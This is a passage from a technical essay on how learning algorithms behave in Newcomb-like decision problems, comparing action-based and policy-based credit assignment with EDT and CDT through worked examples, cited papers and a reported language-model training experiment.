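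Updating both action values in every round has the same effect. The learner would need to know what the other action would have paid, which it can easily work out if it is shown the contents of the opaque box afterwards. Both averages would then cover the same rounds, and the average for two-boxing would be higher by K. Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general result. As long as the other players keep trying all their actions, a learner that updates all its action values at the same rate learns to play a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do.

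Fiez and colleagues correct the marketing averages by a different method, which needs no knowledge of what the other option would have paid. They divide each reward by the probability with which the algorithm chose that option at the time, so that rare choices count for more. Applied to the two blocks of 1,000 rounds, this gives

one-boxing: 900 × 9/0.9 + 100 × 1/0.1 = 10,000

two-boxing: 100 × 14/0.1 + 900 × 6/0.9 = 20,000,

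or 5 and 10 a round. Two-boxing leads by 5, as it does within each block. An ordinary frequency learner can't make this correction, because it doesn't record the probabilities behind its actions.

Fiez and colleagues designed the estimate to show how much an option would have earned if every visitor had seen it. It works for marketing messages because showing a message to more visitors doesn't change what kind of day it is. Against a policy-reading predictor, it reverses the two actions' earnings. It gives 5 a round for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, but a learner that one-boxed in every round would earn 10 a round, and one that always two-boxed would earn 5. The error arises because the weighting leaves the boxes as they were in the actual history. CDT requires this when evaluating a single action, but a learner that took the same action in every round would have had a different policy,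 so the predictor would have filled the boxes differently.

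## Whether credit goes to the action or to the policy

If a predictor reads the learner's probabilities, two-boxing can have the higher average reward when rewards are averaged by action, even though always one-boxing earns twice as much as always two-boxing with the 10-and-5 payoffs. A learner can measure that gap directly if it records each reward under the policy it was following instead of the action it took.

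### Averages for whole policies

Suppose a learner has eleven candidate policies, with p = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Each round, it picks one, draws an action from it and credits the reward to the policy, whichever action came up. A policy's average reward tends to 5 + 5p, which is highest at p = 1. The learner therefore moves to one-boxing, although the predictor never knows how a draw will turn out.

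Oesterheld's convergence proof also works if "action" is replaced with "policy". The predictor responds only to the policy, so the reward under a given policy comes from the same distribution in every round, and the learner only has to keep trying all its candidate policies. The proof also works if the predictor reads the action instead. A policy's average reward is then the mean of the two actions' evidential values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so the best policy always takes the action with the higher value.

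The extreme policies are easy to compare, since p = 1 always yields 10 and p = 0 always yields 5. Mixed policies are harder to compare because their rewards vary. At p = 0.5, a single reward has a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the learner needs roughly 1,000 rounds of each policy before the gap between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 is twice its standard error. A mixed policy can still be worth the extra rounds. In Death in Damascus, a policy-scoring learner whose candidates include an even mix would find it and earn 5 a round, whereas the epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 earns 1.8.

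The number of policies is a more serious obstacle. A learner that faces 20 situations with two actions in each needs 40 action values, but it has 1,048,576 deterministic policies to score. Bell and colleagues expect practical methods to extend ordinary action-scoring algorithms, partly because those algorithms are well developed and partly because most real problems are only partly Newcomblike. In one of their examples, a viewer may avoid a cat video she would enjoy because she knows that if she watches it, the recommendation system will show her little else. The success of a recommendation therefore depends on the system's policy as well as on the video.

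An epsilon-greedy learner could get much of the benefit with little extra work by recording every reward under its greedy action, even when an exploratory move produced the reward. With ε = 0.1, greedy one-boxing then averages 9.5 and greedy two-boxing 5.5. The learner still keeps only two averages. It would have to make each action the greedy one from time to time, which is a simple form of exploring over policies.

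### Credit for what the agent chooses

Thorndike's law of effect concerns responses followed by satisfaction. If an agent randomises, the response could be either the probabilities it uses or the action it draws. Oesterheld (2018), in *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb’s problem*, argues that credit belongs to whatever the agent chooses, so an agent that chooses probabilities and leaves the rest to chance should repeat the probabilities that have led to high payoffs. With the 10-and-5 payoffs, this leads to p = 1, which EDT also recommends when the options are whole policies.

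This rule makes practical sense because an agent cannot choose the outcome of a draw. A learner that finds two-boxing better can therefore act on that finding only by lowering p, which also makes a full box less likely.

### Making rewarded actions likelier

Many modern learning algorithms store no action values at all. A policy-gradient learner adjusts its probabilities directly, making an action likelier in proportion to the reward that followed it. In the simplest version, known as REINFORCE, the learner stores a number θ that determines p through p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). After a reward R it applies

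after one-boxing: new θ = old θ + α · R · (1 − p)

after two-boxing: new θ = old θ − α · R · p,

where α is the learning rate. Against the policy-reading predictor, the expected change in θ is

α · [p(1 − p) · 10p − (1 − p)p · (10p + 5)] = −5α · p(1 − p).

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the learner drifts towards two-boxing. If each step had exactly its expected size and α were 0.01, p would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 530 rounds.

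The method is supposed to climb the slope of the average reward. But that average is 5 + 5p, and its slope is +5. Differentiating p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) piece by piece shows what went missing:

slope = [10p − (10p + 5)] + [p · 10 + (1 − p) · 10] = −5 + 10 = 5.

The first bracket is the gap between the two actions' rewards, with the box left as it is. The second is the direct effect of p on the box, which raises the reward for both actions. In an ordinary bandit problem the second bracket is zero, so the learner follows the true slope. Here the learner follows only the first bracket. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 loses 0.05 a round because the agent takes the second box less often, and gains 0.10 because the opaque box is fuller, but the update reflects only the loss.

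The gain disappears because both actions share it. A fuller box causes a larger increase in the probability of whichever action the learner takes, but the two probabilities must add up to 1, so the extra increases cancel on average. A policy-gradient learner also keeps no record of past rewards, so they can't lead it to one-box as they can for a learner with pooled averages.

The learner can recover the missing term by varying the policy itself. Suppose it averages 7.75 over many rounds at p = 0.55 and 7.25 over many rounds at p = 0.45. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by the change of 0.1 in p gives the true slope, 5. Evolution strategies, a family of training methods for neural networks, work this way. They randomly perturb the network's parameters and move towards the perturbations that score well, so the credit goes to the policy.

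### A language model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 post, describes policy-gradient training on a closely related problem. Two copies of the language model Kimi K2.6 play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can give up one point so that the other gains two. Both copies cooperate with the same probability p, so cooperating earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p. Defecting is better by 1 at every p, but the average payoff over both actions is p, so it rises with p at a slope of +1. According to the post, defecting corresponds to taking the second box when a predictor fills the first with probability p.

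The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. They scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and reinforced it by the difference between its score and the group's mean. With these payoffs, in any group that contains both cooperating and defecting answers, each defecting answer scores about 1.13 points more than each cooperating one. Training converged on defection after 70 steps, while the model's average reward fell.

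One reader asked whether subtracting the group's mean caused this, since it gives no credit when everyone in the group cooperates or everyone defects. The reply was that raw scores would push the model in the same direction on average, but with more noise. The cancellation in the REINFORCE calculation supports that reply.

Another reader thought that an algorithm that lowers its own reward must be badly broken. The post's defenders answered that the final policy would do better than the original one against the same opponent. In the box example, a learner that has moved from p = 0.9 to p = 0 earns 5 a round instead of 9.5, but it would earn 14 if the predictor still filled the box with probability 0.9. Each step improves the policy against the predictor's current probability of filling the box, but the predictor then lowers that probability.

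The training also changed what the model said about decision theory. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Although the training prompts never mentioned decision theory, the model often reasoned before answering, so rewarding defection also reinforced the causal arguments that had led to it. The experimenters designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they do not estimate its size in ordinary training.

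### A machine that fills the box

It is tempting to conclude that crediting actions makes a learner causal. To test this, replace the predictor with a machine. The agent sets p, the machine reads p and then fills the opaque box with that probability, and only afterwards does a random draw select the action. Nobody forecasts anything, and the agent's setting causes the box to be full or empty. The expected payoff from setting p is

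E[U | do(p)] = E[U | p] = 5 + 5p,

so CDT and EDT both choose p = 1.

The action-scoring learner receives the same rewards with the same probabilities as it did from the predictor, so it again drifts towards two-boxing and ends up with 5 a round instead of 10. A follower of CDT who was setting p would not do this, because it means ignoring an ordinary effect of one's own choice.

The learner does match the causal verdict on the narrower question of which action pays more once p is set and the box is filled. Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, and EDT gives the same answer to an agent that is certain of its own p.

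| | Predictor read p in advance | Machine reads p, then fills the box |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, choosing p | p = 0 | p = 1 |
| EDT, choosing p | p = 1 | p = 1 |
| CDT, judging actions with p fixed | Two-box | Two-box |
| EDT, judging actions and certain of p | Two-box | Two-box |
| Action-scoring learner with up-to-date values | Two-box | Two-box |
| Policy-scoring learner | p = 1 | p = 1 |

Neither learner reproduces the first row. Doing so would require knowing whether the box was filled before or after p was set, and a record of policies, actions and rewards doesn't include that. In both columns, the policy-scoring learner matches EDT applied to policies.

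If an action-reading predictor is right nine times in ten, the 10-and-5 payoffs give an average of 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. The expected REINFORCE step is then +3α · p(1 − p), so the same algorithm drifts towards one-boxing, which CDT never recommends when the forecast is already made. The learner therefore has no means of separating causes from correlations. Saying that it "looks causal" can mean only that it compares actions while the chance of a full box is the same for both, as happens when the predictor has no information about the draw.

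Readers of the Kimi post also disagreed about this. One held that policy-gradient training produces EDT, which then two-boxes because the training process already has access to p. Another held that the training produces CDT. They agreed on which actions result when the game's payoffs are the reward, and the second reader suspected that the rest of the dispute might be about terminology.

### How well an evidential agent knows itself

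An agent may not know its own p. The Kimi post suggests trying to estimate how often you play paper in rock-paper-scissors, and notes that your estimate should rise each time you play it. If an agent is uncertain about its policy, its action is still evidence about that policy and therefore about the box.

The post derives a rule for when this evidence is strong enough. Translated to the boxes, EDT recommends one-boxing when

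Var(p) / (m(1 − m)) > K/M,

where m and Var(p) are now the mean and variance of the agent's beliefs about its own p. This is the condition under which one-boxing has the higher pooled average, with the agent's uncertainty taking the place of a changing history. With the 10-and-5 payoffs the threshold is one half. An agent that knows its p is either 0 or 1, but has no idea which, has a ratio of 1 and should one-box. An agent that considers every value of p equally likely has a ratio of 1/3 and should two-box. A U-shaped distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, known as the Jeffreys prior, gives exactly one half, and EDT is indifferent.

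The standard payoffs, with a threshold of only 0.001, make an evidential agent much slower to abandon one-boxing. Suppose it starts by considering every p equally likely and then observes its own actions under a fixed policy. After n rounds its ratio is 1/(n + 3), whatever actions it has observed. It prefers one-boxing until round 997 and two-boxing from then on. It is an evidential agent throughout, and its preference changes because it has learned about its own policy.

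### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole plan

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, EDT also has an action version and a policy version, both defined in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015). At each step, an action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about facts it cannot observe. A policy-evidential agent also treats as evidence everything it would do later, including in situations that may never arise.

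In one example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent and an action-evidential agent would both refuse to pet the kitten, since petting it is a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent counts this refusal in advance as evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count the refusal as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

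Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. Choosing such a policy for one step is the same as choosing an action, so the two versions agree about any single decision. They disagree about Newcomb's problem only because the agent can randomise.

They also prove that CDT has no such division, because setting all of one's future actions from outside reveals no more about the hidden facts than setting only the next one. Their proof assumes that a policy affects the world only through the actions it produces. This assumption fails for the machine that reads p, since setting p changes the box but setting the action does not. In that case, CDT also gives one answer about policies and another about actions.

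Something similar happens in their version of Newcomb's problem with a contract. The agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. A causal agent signs if the prediction is still to come, because signing makes two-boxing worse than one-boxing and so causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the predictor is correct, the agent leaves with $700,000. An evidential agent one-boxes without the contract, so it keeps the $300,000.

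### Selection among types

Evolution credits inherited types, through the number of their descendants, rather than single actions or numbers such as p. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model two populations, predictors and the people they predict, whose members are randomly paired with each other. A predictor observes the other player's type and can infer that player's choice from it. One type accounts for its own predictability when calculating expected utility and one-boxes, while the other ignores its predictability and two-boxes. Evolution favours the one-boxing type as long as the players are predictable.

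With payoffs of 10 and 5, this could happen quickly. Suppose, in a simpler model than theirs, that the predictor always identifies each player's type correctly and players leave descendants in proportion to their winnings. One-boxers get 10 and two-boxers get 5, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles every generation. If one-boxers start as 1 per cent of the population, they make up 91 per cent after ten generations.

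Albert and Heiner add an explicit causal analysis to show that their result does not depend on unusual assumptions about causation. A player's type exists before the prediction and influences both the prediction and the choice, much as the setting of p comes before the machine fills the box. A two-boxer can therefore accept the result. If she could design a descendant before any predictor had examined it, she should, by CDT, build a one-boxer.

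Policy-gradient training resembles selection within a single population whose members play one another. In the Kimi game, defectors in such a population outscore cooperators whatever the population's p. One commenter on that post imagined many separate populations, with the most successful ones spreading. A population that cooperates nine times in ten averages 0.9 points and one that cooperates one time in ten averages 0.1, so competition between populations favours cooperation. The commenter left open which pressure would be stronger.

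### An agent built to score policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an artificial agent that compares whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents that cannot assign a probability to every possibility. Such an agent calculates each policy's expected reward under every model in a set of world models, then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. Its policies may choose actions at random, and in a Newcomb-like problem each model can make the reward depend on the policy itself.

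With the paper's $10 and $1 boxes and a predictor of accuracy α, a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p

on average, which rises with p when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 and always two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy and earned the corresponding reward. The same approach also found the best policies in Death in Damascus, which can require randomising.

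The experimenters gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem. They did not run a classical agent on the problem. They compared the theories only in words, saying that CDT would two-box and EDT would one-box for what they regard as the wrong reason. The result confirms that scoring policies leads to one-boxing when the agent has a correct model, but it does not show an advantage over EDT, which makes the same choice here.

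The classical agents with measured results were tested without a predictor. In one test, two slot machines pay out with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better machine also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse case. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for the true world. The Bayesian agents in this table always take the action with the highest expected reward.

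| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.5% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 64.5% | 624 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong assumption, but no better than one with a correct assumption. When risky worlds are rare, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret. These figures measure the value of preparing for the worst. They don't help decide whether credit should go to actions or policies, because the machines respond only to the action the agent takes.

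*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* studies, in theory, how agents learn when they meet the same problem repeatedly. It covers Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, with transparent boxes and with a slightly noisy predictor, as well as XOR Blackmail. It also states a theorem on when the best behaviour in the learning model is also best in the original problem.

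## Whose past choices fill the record

Every frequency learner discussed so far has learned from its own rounds. A designer could also start a learner off with other people's results, much as a person might read medical statistics before deciding how to live. The two kinds of record lead to the same choice against a predictor that is equally accurate about everyone, but to opposite choices in the smoking lesion, another standard puzzle in the dispute between EDT and CDT.

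### The smoking lesion

In this puzzle, which Neal used in defending two-boxing, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also tends to give them cancer. Smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. *Functional Decision Theory* credits the puzzle to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. CDT recommends smoking, but most writers think EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is a sign of having the lesion.

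Suppose 20 per cent of people have the lesion. Of the carriers, 90 per cent smoke, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Cancer develops in 80 per cent of carriers and 5 per cent of others, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −1,000.

Among 1,000 people there are then 260 smokers, of whom 180 are carriers, and 148 of the smokers get cancer. Of the 740 abstainers only 20 are carriers, and 52 get cancer. The averages in the population's record are

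smoking: 10 − 1,000 · (148/260) = −559

abstaining: −1,000 · (52/740) = −70.

A learner that relies on this record abstains.

Now take a learner that keeps its own record. Treat each round as a new life, with a new draw for the lesion. The learner takes the action with the higher average, except when a coin toss tells it to explore. Neither the averages nor the coin has any connection with the lesion it happens to have in that round. It therefore has the lesion in 20 per cent of the rounds in which it smokes and 20 per cent of those in which it abstains, and its cancer rate is 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 20 per cent either way. Its averages tend to

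smoking: 10 − 200 = −190

abstaining: −200.

So it smokes. The learner that followed the population's record might have expected to average −70 by abstaining, but it too gets −200.

The misleading record also takes much less data to show a clear gap. About five smokers and five abstainers from the population are enough for the gap of 489 to be twice its standard error. The gap in the learner's own record is only 10, so the learner needs about 12,800 rounds of each action to reach the same threshold.

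If the learner kept the same lesion status in every round, it would still learn to smoke. With the lesion, it would average −790 when it smoked and −800 when it didn't. Without the lesion, the averages would be −40 and −50. A learner with a fixed eye colour came to take both boxes in Bluecomb for the same reason.

### What selects the actions

Apart from the effects of its actions, a learner's own record contains only correlations that arise through whatever selects those actions. In the population, the lesion causes the urges that lead people to smoke, so smoking correlates with the lesion. The learner selects its actions using averages of past outcomes and a random draw, neither of which the lesion affects, so that correlation is missing from its record. An action-reading predictor forecasts the action selected, including the result of the draw, so the correlation between one-boxing and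 a full box remains. The same learner therefore smokes and one-boxes.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently smoke in the smoking lesion problem and take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* shows why the two problems look alike. Relabeling the lesion as a disposition to two-box and cancer as an empty box can leave the probabilities unchanged. The paper nevertheless recommends smoking and one-boxing, because the prediction depends on a model of the agent's decision and the lesion does not. It illustrates the difference with two binding commitments offered to a follower of CDT. She would accept a commitment to take one box that began before the prediction, because it would improve her prospects. She would refuse a commitment to abstain from smoking, even one that began before the cancer spread, because it would not improve them.

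The learner comes to make the same two choices without a model of either problem. In XOR Blackmail, however, an agent following the paper's theory refuses to pay, while the learner's averages are higher for paying if the blackmailer foresees the learner's exploratory moves.

A learner that uses only its own record can still be misled if urges sometimes determine its choices. Suppose that in some rounds it acts on urges just as the population does, and in the rest it tosses a fair coin. Once urges determine more than about 2.6 per cent of its choices, abstaining has the better average payoff in its record. The threshold is so low because cancer is a hundred times as bad as smoking is good. Abstaining still prevents no cancer, so the learner's record leads it to give up the pleasure of smoking without any benefit.

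### The tickle defence

A learner with this problem could note in each round whether it felt an urge. Suppose that 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of others feel one, and that the lesion influences the choice in no other way. The expected results are then:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the urge | −559 | −569 |
| Felt no urge | −60 | −70 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both rows. The population's record covers only two of the four cells, because everyone who felt the urge smoked and everyone else didn't. The difference between −559 and −70 is therefore a difference between people who felt the urge and people who didn't.

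The tickle defence of EDT is named after such an urge, or "tickle". Once the agent has noticed the urge, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking.

The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence to agents who feel no distinct urge. He assumed that a lesion could make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a "metatickle". As Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument, Eells's assumption means that

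P(smoke | T, lesion) = P(smoke | T, no lesion),

from which it follows that

P(lesion | smoke, T) = P(lesion | abstain, T).

So an agent who knows T learns nothing more about the lesion from her act. The same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But Neal's conditions rule out a tickle there, because an inclination that revealed what the box holds would change the probability that the forecast is right given her action.

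Eells also left open how an agent comes to know her beliefs and desires. Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process, in which the agent's probability x of two-boxing rises when two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls when one-boxing does. As x approaches 0 or 1, she becomes more certain of what she will do and her act gives her less evidence about the box, so the gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing shrinks to zero.

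Suppose this gap is 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when x is one half, and use the 10-and-5 payoffs. One-boxing has the higher value when the gap exceeds 0.5, which happens when x is between 0.19 and 0.81. An agent who starts above 0.81 becomes certain that she will take both boxes. One who starts between 0 and 0.81 ends at 0.19, where the actions have equal value, and stays undecided. The learner with pooled averages ended in much the same two ways.

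Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the undecided agent has stopped thinking too early. Even if her actions are equally attractive, they may still be evidence about the box, in which case further reflection could tell her more. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking whatever x is, because she keeps learning about her own inclinations. If each spell of reflection halved a gap of 0.8, it would be below 0.5 after one spell and below the standard problem's threshold of 0.001 after ten. Once the gap is below the threshold, two-boxing has the higher evidential value. She may lean towards one box at first, but she ends up certain that she will take both.

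### How much self-knowledge can do

David Lewis had already objected to Eells that partly rational agents need advice too. Such an agent may act on something besides her beliefs and desires, or be unable to tell how strong they are. Huttegger answers that CDT also asks more than most people can manage, and that a comparison of the two theories should use the best version of each. This answers Lewis as far as the comparison goes, but it leaves the partly rational agent without advice.

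Huttegger accepts that, however much she reflects, an agent may still believe that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she cannot discover herself. He says such an agent does not act "with integrity", because something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice.

When a predictor has obtained a frequency learner's random seed, the seed is a hidden factor of this kind. The seed is not a defect in the learner, and it would be odd to say that the learner lacks integrity, since drawing at random is part of how it normally chooses.

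According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the tickle defence fails when the agent cannot examine itself or when it counts itself among agents that decide in a similar way. The frequency learner cannot examine itself, yet it smokes, because the lesion never influenced its selection. In another version in the paper, an honest, all-knowing predictor announces that the agent either has the lesion and will smoke, or lacks it and will not. Self-knowledge doesn't help EDT here, though smoking is still the right choice according to the paper. If such announcements were true in every round, including exploratory rounds, the learner's averages would be −790 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so it would abstain, as EDT recommends.

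Khan finds that Huttegger's reconciliation does not extend to Death in Damascus. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1. Simple EDT recommends staying, since Death will probably be in the agent's city either way and staying avoids the loss. One form of CDT that includes deliberation recommends fleeing with probability 0.474. Huttegger's process leads an evidential agent to that mixture only with further assumptions that Khan considers questionable.

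### Does the smoking learner contradict EDT?

EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, given everything it knows. This learner does not choose as the people in that population did, so it can smoke without departing from EDT, even though the population's frequencies favor not smoking.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that the record EDT needs can also come from watching similar agents face the same problem. For the smoking lesion, these agents must select their actions in the same way as the learner. Copies of the learner, each with its own coin and its own draw for the lesion, could safely share their records. Records from people who smoke because they feel an urge could give the learner the wrong averages, even if those people were like it in every other respect.

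*Egan and Agents* discusses a related argument about human agents by the philosopher Huw Price. In his example, a bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, but the chocolate itself is harmless. In the paper's figures, 25 per cent of people are in this state, including 90 per cent of those who eat chocolate and 20 per cent of those who don't. A migraine has a value of −100 and the chocolate a value of 1. With these frequencies, the expected value under EDT is −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining.

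Price objects that the figure of 20 per cent describes people who mostly had no craving. Someone who abstains to avoid bad news belongs to a different group, for which he has no figure. Price concludes that this person should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate. *Egan and Agents* grants the premise for the sake of argument but recommends guessing instead. It proposes using the same probability of the state for both actions, for instance the midpoint of 55 per cent, which gives −54 for eating and −55 for abstaining.

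A frequency learner can measure the figure that Price's agent lacks. If it tried both actions, it would find itself in the state a quarter of the time with either one. Its average payoff would be −24 for eating and −25 for abstaining.

*Functional Decision Theory* raises a similar objection to the smoking lesion. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. The puzzle works only if the agent unknowingly lives among people who decide differently from her. The paper says that her probabilities are misleading and recommends that philosophers abandon the puzzle.

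However, the old correlation could remain in a shared record. Suppose people in one generation read the original statistics and abstain, except that one in twenty, chosen at random, smokes. Smokers in that generation average −190 and abstainers −200, so anyone who learned from that generation alone would smoke. If people instead added each generation's results to the original record, it would take 198 such generations before smoking had the better average.

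Sjölander proposes judging a decision theory by what would happen if a whole population had to follow it. By that measure, a rule of abstaining yields −200 per person and a rule of smoking −190. An evidentialist can therefore accept what the learner does, since it applies EDT's formula to better data. CDT also recommends smoking, so the learner's choice here is no evidence that it reasons causally.

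### When hidden factors sway the inclination

The lesion cannot affect the learner's averages or coin, but it may affect a gambler's or a doctor's first impulse. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) study bandit problems in which hidden factors influence both an agent's inclinations and the reward from each action.

Their main example is a greedy casino with two slot machines. Which machine attracts a gambler depends on whether she is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, though she doesn't realise this. The casino uses sensors to detect both factors and sets the odds against her. A sober gambler wins 10 per cent of the time on the machine that attracts her and 50 per cent on the other. For a drunk gambler, the figures are 20 and 40 per cent. Half the gamblers are drunk.

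| How the gambler chooses | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Follows her inclination | 15% |
| Tosses a coin | 30% |
| Goes against her inclination | 45% |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time. Inspectors send gamblers to machines at random, measure exactly 30 per cent on each and find nothing wrong. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than choosing a machine at random. When an algorithm ignores gamblers' inclinations, each machine pays out 30 per cent of the time, so the algorithm's averages are accurate but give it no reason to prefer either machine.

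The remedy is to interrupt the agent just before it acts, record what it was about to do, and keep a separate average for each combination of inclination and action. For an agent inclined to action x, the rule is to choose the action a that maximises

E[reward if the agent takes a | inclined to x].

In the smoking example, adding the inclination leaves smoking the better choice in both rows. In the casino example, adding it makes the better choice the opposite of whatever the agent was about to do.

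Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of play and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. A standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, fell about 150 wins short of the best possible play. The same algorithm fell only 11 short when it also recorded the inclination. A third version, which also used the record of ordinary gamblers to set its starting values and gave extra weight to the action that looked better, fell about 1 short. Most of the improvement came from recording the inclination.

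In the third version, the algorithm uses other people's choices without being misled by them. Ordinary gamblers always follow their inclination, so their record is good evidence of what happens to an agent that does the same. The algorithm uses the record only for that purpose and learns from its own experience what happens when it resists its inclination.

In a second simulation, ordinary gamblers won 40 per cent of the time on the first machine and 15 per cent on the second, but random assignment gave 35 and 37.5 per cent. A learner that copied the gamblers' record would choose the first machine, and one that relied on its own averages would choose the second. Both would do worse than a learner that always resisted the inclination. Gamblers attracted to the first machine would win 60 per cent of the time on the second, and those attracted to the second would win 30 per cent on the first,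 which gives 45 per cent overall. Standard Thompson sampling fell about 84 wins short of the best play, compared with 13 for the version that recorded inclinations and 5 for the full method.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best rule that can depend on the inclination never does worse than the best rule that doesn't depend on it. This is because the first group of rules includes every rule in the second. The two best rules do equally well if no hidden factor affects both the inclination and the reward.

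The method works only if the learner can act against the inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule what a patient or doctor is inclined to do. A learner that could never overrule an inclination would have averages only for following each one.

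## Which observations divide the record

The casino algorithm won more often once it kept separate averages for each inclination. Its choices could not change how often it had each inclination, so the best choice for each inclination was also the best overall. This can fail when a predictor makes what the learner observes depend on what it is going to do. The learner may then earn less with separate averages than with a single set.

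Q(o, a) is the average reward from taking action a in rounds where the learner first observed o. If the rewards for a given observation and action always come from the same distribution, the earlier convergence proof applies within each observation, and Q(o, a) converges to E[R | o, a]. EDT maximises the same quantity, because it conditions on both the action and everything the agent knows.

### Betting on the Yankees

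In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) imagines that Mary bets on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90 per cent of the time. Mary must bet on one of the two teams in each game. A Yankees bet wins $1 or loses $2, and a Red Sox bet wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of both the games and her choices tells her whether she will win her bet.

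Suppose a learner takes Mary's place and picks its bets by tossing a coin for 1,000 games, with the predictor foreseeing every toss. The expected results are:

| | Told it would win | Told it would lose | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees bet | 450 games, +$1 each | 50 games, −$2 each | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox bet | 50 games, +$2 each | 450 games, −$1 each | −$0.70 |

The Red Sox bet is better by $1 after either message, but the Yankees bet is better by $1.40 over all games. This is Simpson's paradox, which also appeared in the averages pooled over a changing policy.

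A learner that ignores the messages will back the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents a game, but one that keeps separate averages for the two messages will always back the Red Sox and lose an average of 70 cents. It needs only one game with each of the four combinations of message and bet to learn this, because the reward for a given combination never varies. It then hears in nine games out of ten that it is going to lose. Backing the Yankees would make the message that it will win the more common one, but its averages don't include how often each message comes.

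EDT recommends the same bet as the learner that loses money. Under EDT, Mary compares $1 with $2 if she hears that she will win, and −$2 with −$1 if she hears that she will lose. CDT treats the result of the game as a fact outside her control and values the bets at +$0.70 and −$0.70 whatever the predictor says. Arntzenius adds in a footnote that his causal agent must have no opinion about which bet it will make. Without that assumption, an agent that expected to back the Yankees and heard that it would lose could infer a Red Sox victory. It would then prefer the Red Sox bet, but once it expected to make that bet, it would infer a Yankees victory and want to switch back.

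Arntzenius first uses these bets without a predictor, to show how a badly chosen list of possibilities can lead to a wrong calculation. Someone who lists "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", and gives each a probability that doesn't depend on the bet, will always prefer the Red Sox. This ignores the fact that a Yankees bet wins nine times in ten and a Red Sox bet one time in ten. When there is a predictor, it tells Mary which possibility is actual, so she can't correct the calculation by using these frequencies.

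In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) defend EDT by arguing that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. The first objection draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when it makes sense to believe in backward causation.

Such an example is coherent for a learner whose bet in each game is the same whichever message it hears. This is true of the coin-tossing learner and the one that always backs the Red Sox, so a programmer could simulate both and observe the loss. The example can be incoherent for other learners. Suppose a learner backs the Yankees whenever it hears that it will win, and the Red Sox whenever it hears that it will lose. If the Red Sox are about to win, either message would turn out false.

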